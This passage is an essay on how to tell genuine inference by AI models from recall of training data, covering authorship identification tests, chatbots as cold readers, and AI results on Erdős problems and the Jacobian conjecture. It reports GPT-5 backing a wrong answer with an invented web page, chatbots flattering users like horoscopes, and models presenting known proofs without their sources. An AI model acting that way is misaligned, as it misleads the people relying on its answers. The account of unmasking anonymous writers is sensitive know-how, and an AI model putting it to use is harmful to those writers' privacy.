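| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

The models could not have got these scores by guessing the same name each time. Even if one person had written 100 of the reviews, always naming that person would be right less than 1% of the time. The models also could not have memorised the answers.

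Early on, the researchers noticed that when they ran Claude through Claude Code, a programming tool, it quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text by that person. Because of this leak, they used the API for nearly all their tests. Fable 5.2 also refused more often through Claude Code, giving no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. Such differences may explain some of the conflicting reports about Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

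Desai and colleagues also measured how much a paper's subject alone reveals about who wrote it. They gave Opus 5.5 information about 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who worked on each problem, without asking who had written the paper. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the main text and asked to name the author, it was right for 76%. Knowledge of who works on what can therefore account for much of its success with papers. The main text added 23 percentage points, but this gain may not come from style, because a paper also describes methods and cites earlier work.

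Some reviewers also cite their own papers. Among 1,559 recently published reviews, Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest. Only 106 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation explains a minority of the correct identifications.

To separate wording from content, the researchers had Gemini rewrite texts in a less recognisable style while keeping the meaning. The "private reviews" in the table are 398 reviews that six researchers wrote and volunteered.

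| Text and model | Author named before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews, Opus 5.5 and Argon | about 41% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories, Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers, Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

The drop is large for private reviews, so the original wording evidently mattered there. It is small for papers, where the subject and references remain after rewriting. The comparison is imperfect because a rewrite can leave some of the author's style or remove a revealing detail, and the largest drop comes from only six people.

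As Piper suspected, models do best on people who have written a lot in public. Fable 5.2 matched 69% of Reddit comments to the right username if the user had posted more than 500 times in that forum during the past year, but only 2% if the user had not posted there. It named 76% of the ICML reviewers it rated as most familiar and none of those it rated as completely unfamiliar. Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed only four of 29 stories under 500 words, so a correct answer from 125 words is unusual unless the writer is very familiar or the subject gives a strong hint.

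Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether its answer was right. On the public texts, 87% of its answers were correct when it gave a confidence of 25% or more. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous writer could ignore the less confident guesses and be wrong much less often.

These results make Piper's report much more credible than it was in April, but they don't explain why Claude recognised her first 125 words. An investigator with several texts and web access can also identify authors that a model with one text can't. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that summarises what people reveal about themselves online, searches for possible matches and ranks them. It can link two accounts through personal details, even if the person's writing style is unremarkable.

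### Chatbots as cold readers

The software writer Baldur Bjarnason argued in 2023 that chatbots seem intelligent for the same reason that psychics seem to read minds. People who already believe in the technology are more likely to use it, and publicity leads them to expect intelligence and excuse mistakes. The chatbot gives answers that sound specific but would suit many people, and users connect them to their own situation.

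Bjarnason thought that training on human ratings made this worse. Raters often lack the knowledge or time to check facts, so they may reward answers that sound confident and personal. A chatbot could learn a cold reader's techniques this way without anyone intending it.

This explains the flattering portraits that became popular in 2024, when users asked ChatGPT to tell them something they might not know about themselves. In *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, Willison (2024) reports that ChatGPT praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity". It had only a few stored notes about him, mostly on his software projects. Many programmers would accept that description, just as nearly all Forer's students accepted theirs. Rating the portrait blind against portraits of other programmers would show whether it described Willison in particular.

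Bjarnason went further and took the illusion as a reason to doubt that language models reason at all. That doesn't follow, because people can be too easily impressed by a system that also has real abilities. His account of training is also incomplete for newer models, which developers now train partly on problems with checkable answers, where an answer gets no reward for sounding right.

Cold reading works when the listener decides whether a statement fits. The ICML test scored answers against the conference's records, so a vague or flattering answer got no credit. The same is true of a photograph test if the tester scores each guess by its distance from the true place. If the test includes foils, the tester also knows how much a lucky guess would help. A model could still do well by using cues or leaked answers, but persuasion would not improve its score.

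His argument does fit how people judged the prompt used with the photographs. People who used Piper's long prompt saw o3 succeed and gave the prompt some of the credit, much as Hyman's clients credited their palms. Nobody had checked whether a short prompt would do as well, although Goedecke's test took only about six hours and cost $15.

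## Erdős problems: new proofs and answers already in print

An unsolved mathematical problem can test inference because its solution can't have leaked into the training data, but it is hard to know that a problem is unsolved. Mathematicians have published so much that a solution can be in print for decades before anyone connects it to the problem. A model trained on that solution may present it as a discovery, and checking that the proof is correct will not reveal where it came from.

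Much of the evidence comes from questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and died in 1996. He asked thousands of questions and often offered cash prizes for answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 and put them on a website.

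### What "open" meant

Bloom's website marks each problem as open or solved, and "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the label meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

Such searches are hard because Erdős's questions and other people's answers are scattered over many papers. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of Bubeck's colleagues, spent some time as a graduate student on what is now problem 490. He eventually found that it had been solved in a paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which doesn't identify the problem. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, in some cases because somebody had rediscovered an old proof.

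### Ten solutions in October 2025

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that the episode began one evening when Sawhney, by then at Columbia University, was idly browsing Bloom's site. He gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first attempt. Erdős had posed the problem in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so checking them all by hand would have taken a very long time. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then had GPT-5 search the internet for solutions to every open problem, and it found ten.

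eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Kevin Weil, then a vice president of OpenAI, announced in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) quotes Bloom as calling the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation". The researchers had asked GPT-5 for references and it gave them, so it had not hidden its sources. The mistake was to describe the result of a literature search as if the model had solved the problems.

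The searches involved some inference. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question and proves a more general result in different terms, so GPT-5 had to recognise that this result implied an answer to the question. The answer to problem 1043 was in a side remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For problem 750, the published theorem was about a slightly different question, and GPT-5 added the easy step that turned it into a partial answer.

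### The DeepMind study

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested a model on every Erdős problem then marked open and reported its failures as well as its successes. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team, led by Google DeepMind, gave all 700 problems to Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia checks its own answers, and it passed 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and left the other 12 undecided, for instance because the question was too open-ended.

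| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

63 answers were technically correct, but 50 relied on a misprint, a missing condition or an ambiguous term that made the problem too easy. The remaining 13 fall into four categories.

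| Category | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia gave the first correct solution that the team knows of | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | It gave the first correct answer to one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | It gave a correct solution, and people later found one in print | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | It pointed to a published solution itself | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

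Only the four solutions in the first two categories count as new. Feng and colleagues thought that none of them would justify a research paper by itself, and that some were no harder than student exercises.

At one stage the team thought it had nine new solutions. It had five when it published the study, and a revised version in February 2026 reduced this to four. The reductions came from discoveries about earlier work, not from errors in the mathematics. The team found identifying earlier work harder than checking the proofs, and describes its count as an upper limit on the number of new solutions.

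Problem 935 was the last to be removed from the list of new results. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that the question was almost identical to part of problem 367, where he had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025. Aletheia probably did not copy it from him. According to its logs, it never opened that page, and he posted the comment after the model's knowledge cutoff and less than three weeks before Aletheia's run ended, which leaves little time for it to have entered any training data. The evidence that Aletheia worked out its answer is therefore better than for many results still listed as new, even though someone else was first. However, experts know the method well, so Aletheia could still have learned its main idea from other texts.

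### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues use the phrase "subconscious plagiarism" to describe a model reproducing what it learned in training without naming the source. The human equivalent is cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a memory for a new idea.

Bubeck and colleagues describe a clear example. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, had wondered for years how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. They asked GPT-5, which first gave a wrong answer, supported by faulty arguments and an invented web page. When they objected, it produced an elegant proof that the code needs at least half as many checks as they had expected. They then found a construction showing that half is enough, and believed they had solved the problem. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer almost three years earlier, including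 exactly the proof that GPT-5 had given.

In a new session, someone asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question. It gave the right answer and cited the theorem in Alon's paper. This resembles Dickinson's second session with the woman who had read *Countess Maud*, when he asked her for the source instead of the story. But GPT-5 Pro can search the web, so its answer doesn't prove that it remembered the paper. An identical proof is better evidence of copying, though two people can find the same short proof independently.

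For the problems whose published solutions Aletheia seemed to have rediscovered, Feng and colleagues searched its logs for signs that it had opened those solutions and found none. This is good evidence that the agent did not look up the answers while it worked, but almost no evidence against recall from training. The logs cover only what the model read and wrote during the run, and a model that had learned a proof in training could reproduce it without opening the source. A clean log is therefore expected whether the model recalled the proof or derived it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect leakage from training.

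Problem 1089 shows how hard it is to tell inference from leakage. It concerns how many points a high-dimensional space can hold if only a few different distances may occur between them. Two mathematicians had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked. That paper never appears in Aletheia's log, but its sequel, which has almost the same authors and title, appears repeatedly. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism. But Aletheia openly took half of its proof from the sequel, so it may instead have worked out the rest from there.

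Google could search Gemini's training data for the 1981 remark, as its researchers searched PaLM's for translations, but finding the remark would not show that Gemini had used it.

### Problem 397 and the Chinese contest

Problem 397 concerns c(m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. For example, c(2) = 6, c(3) = 20, c(4) = 70 and c(6) = 924. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many ways to multiply some of the numbers c(m) together and get the same result as multiplying some others, using each at most once.

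Aletheia answered no, and gave a recipe that works for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

c(k) × c(2k − 2) × c(8k² − 8k + 2) = c(k − 1) × c(2k) × c(8k² − 8k + 1)

With k = 3, this becomes c(3) × c(4) × c(50) = c(2) × c(6) × c(49). The first two numbers on the left multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400, and the first two on the right to 6 × 924 = 5,544, which is 3.96 times as much. Each c(m) is 4 − 2/m times c(m − 1), so c(50) is 4 − 0.04 = 3.96 times c(49), and the two sides are equal. For any other k, 2(2k − 1)² takes the place of 50, and it is always a whole number.

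After Aletheia's run, other people got the same answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro together with Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic. Then someone noticed that the problem was essentially the same as a 2012 question used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The question was on a public forum, where one user had complained that it was too easy.

Both models may well have read the contest question and a solution. That would explain why they gave the same recipe, but so would the recipe being the easiest one to find. A person can solve the problem without having seen the answer, since the contest's organisers expected schoolchildren to do so. If a model that had never seen the question would solve it half the time, a correct solution can at most double the odds that the model was recalling an answer.

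A twin test of newly invented questions could show whether the models can solve problems of this kind without the forum, but not how Aletheia arrived at this recipe.

### Problem 333 at Christmas

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price were trying batches of Erdős problems on GPT-5.2. They had noticed that it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had.

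A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had fallen for this, and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

Aletheia had dealt with the same problem earlier that month, but it had cited the published solution. If both models relied on that solution, they differed only in whether they cited it. A prompt that presents a problem as easy and asks for a proof gives a model no reason to mention a source. Asking separately whether anyone has solved the problem is an easy precaution. By November 2025, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others had begun to post on the website when a model searched for a published solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call these posts a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in print.

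In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody found an earlier solution. But Barreto stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. So a result can be new and still take most of its ideas from a few known papers.

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, but this check does not show whether the proof is new or whether a model derived it itself. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, emphasise that a verified proof may still answer a different question from the intended one or repeat a known result. For problem 333, the program would have accepted a correct proof whether it came from GPT-5.2 or from the 1977 paper.

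### Counting the failures

On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues reported their failures prominently. Leaving them out would have been selective reporting. Selective reporting usually makes luck look like ability, but luck hardly matters with proofs, because a false proof does not become true after many attempts.

Testing a model on many problems can pick out the leaked answers. Suppose a model cannot solve any open problem but has memorized an overlooked published solution to one in every hundred listed problems. If someone tries it on all 700, it will produce about seven correct proofs, all of them leaked. A reader who hears only about those seven will think the model solves open problems. In Feng's study, nine of the 13 good answers were already in the literature.

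Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise a lecture in which Tao similarly complained that AI companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much human experts helped and how much of the solution was already in print. Tao has also started a public register of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. In early February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight problems that language models had fully solved on their own and two that they had partly solved. By August, according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom's list contained 565 solved problems, including those solved by humans, and 652 open ones.

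Reported success rates can need correcting. In May 2026, another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine were statements from only seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously settled four of them.

OpenAI published ten new results in August and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who confirmed that there had been failures but gave no number. In October the company released 722 papers on 372 problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had tried about 4,000 problems, which makes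 the success rate about 9%. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, and had published its prompts for only ten.

Adamczewski and Bloom removed most of these uncertainties by fixing the list in advance. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting among those open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, no internet access and no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more.

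The choice of problems also guards against leakage. Most of the 68 had attracted a lot of attention for decades, so an overlooked solution in an old paper is much less likely. Bloom had earlier criticised people who used his whole list to measure progress in AI, partly because many of its problems were obscure.

Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74 in all six attempts, and a first look suggests that it used three different arguments. It proved problem 126 four times, also with three different arguments. A model reciting a single leaked proof would be unlikely to vary it so much.

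Another of its results concerns a 1931 problem that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, no two selections have the same total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any set of n numbers with this property is at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power of n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

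By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounts for many of the solutions. The latest published knowledge cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of the problems were solved. Future models may train on the proofs, so Epoch AI suggests leaving out problems solved before a model's cutoff.

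### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives fairly many such pairs. For example, the steps (5, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have length 5, so in a grid with a spacing of one-fifth, each joins points one unit apart. Larger grids allow more such steps, but the number of steps grows so slowly that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any ε above zero, he expected at most n^(1+ε) pairs once n is large enough.

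In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by proving that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

The proof replaces the grid with similar arrangements in more and more dimensions, built from number fields, which are number systems larger than the fractions. A number in such a system has f coordinates, each of which is a point in a plane. The proof finds many steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, then keeps only one coordinate. The points then lie in an ordinary plane, and points joined by these steps are still one unit apart.

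Suppose that there are A^f points altogether and that each has about B^f others at distance 1, where B is greater than 1. Then the number of pairs is roughly

A^f × B^f = n^(1 + log B / log A), where n = A^f

If A is a million and B is 2, the exponent is about 1.05. As f grows, n grows without limit but the exponent stays the same, which Erdős thought impossible. The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of number fields for which A and B stay fixed, and a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides one.

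The real exponent in the version by Alon and colleagues exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^(−38), so nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing points on a computer. Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

A leaked answer is not a plausible explanation for this result. Alon and colleagues write that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so the model's training texts would have favored the wrong answer. A model that merely echoed expert opinion would have produced a faulty proof that Erdős was right.

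The answer "false" alone would have been weak evidence of inference, because a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The proof is stronger evidence because it is far too long and exact to be a lucky guess. *Beyond the Library*, published in June 2026, describes a further check, a version of the proof in almost 15,000 lines of Lean that assumes only two older theorems.

The disproof could have leaked only if someone had written it down where OpenAI's software could collect it and no mathematician had noticed. That is roughly what happened with problem 1089, but hardly anyone was looking for an answer to it, whereas mathematicians had been writing papers about the unit distance problem for 80 years. The nine who checked the proof traced its ideas back through the literature and named no earlier disproof. The people who prompted the model also could not have given away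 an answer they did not know. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one go, and people later used another OpenAI tool to improve the presentation.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already known. Golod and Shafarevich's theorem is a classic. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to find suitable numbers in a number field, and other mathematicians had used the same kind of infinite sequence to design codes and pack spheres. The idea of using number fields against the conjecture was not entirely new either. The model's new step was to let the dimension of the number field grow without limit. The model almost certainly learned the older ideas in training, and it turned to them in its written reasoning, where it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

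This does not make the result leakage, because none of those texts contained the answer, but it does make the proof weaker evidence of originality. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, and warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance proof to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

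### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new place by adding and multiplying its coordinates. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

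The conjecture is false. Adamczewski and Bloom record that on 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had helped to discover. The counterexample also works in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged.

Checking such a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. The check is quick once someone has supplied the map and the two points.

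This ease of checking is a strong argument against a leak. Anyone who had knowingly published the map would have settled a famous problem, and other mathematicians could have confirmed it almost immediately. Someone could conceivably have published it for another purpose. Feng and colleagues mention a 1947 example by Marshall Hall that disproved problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it. But even if Claude had read such an example, it would still have had to recognise that the example disproved the conjecture, which is also inference.

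It is less clear how much of the inference was Claude's. Alpöge could not have leaked an answer nobody knew, but an expert can suggest which kinds of map to try and reject the unpromising ones. Dividing the credit would require the full record of their exchanges, including failed attempts.
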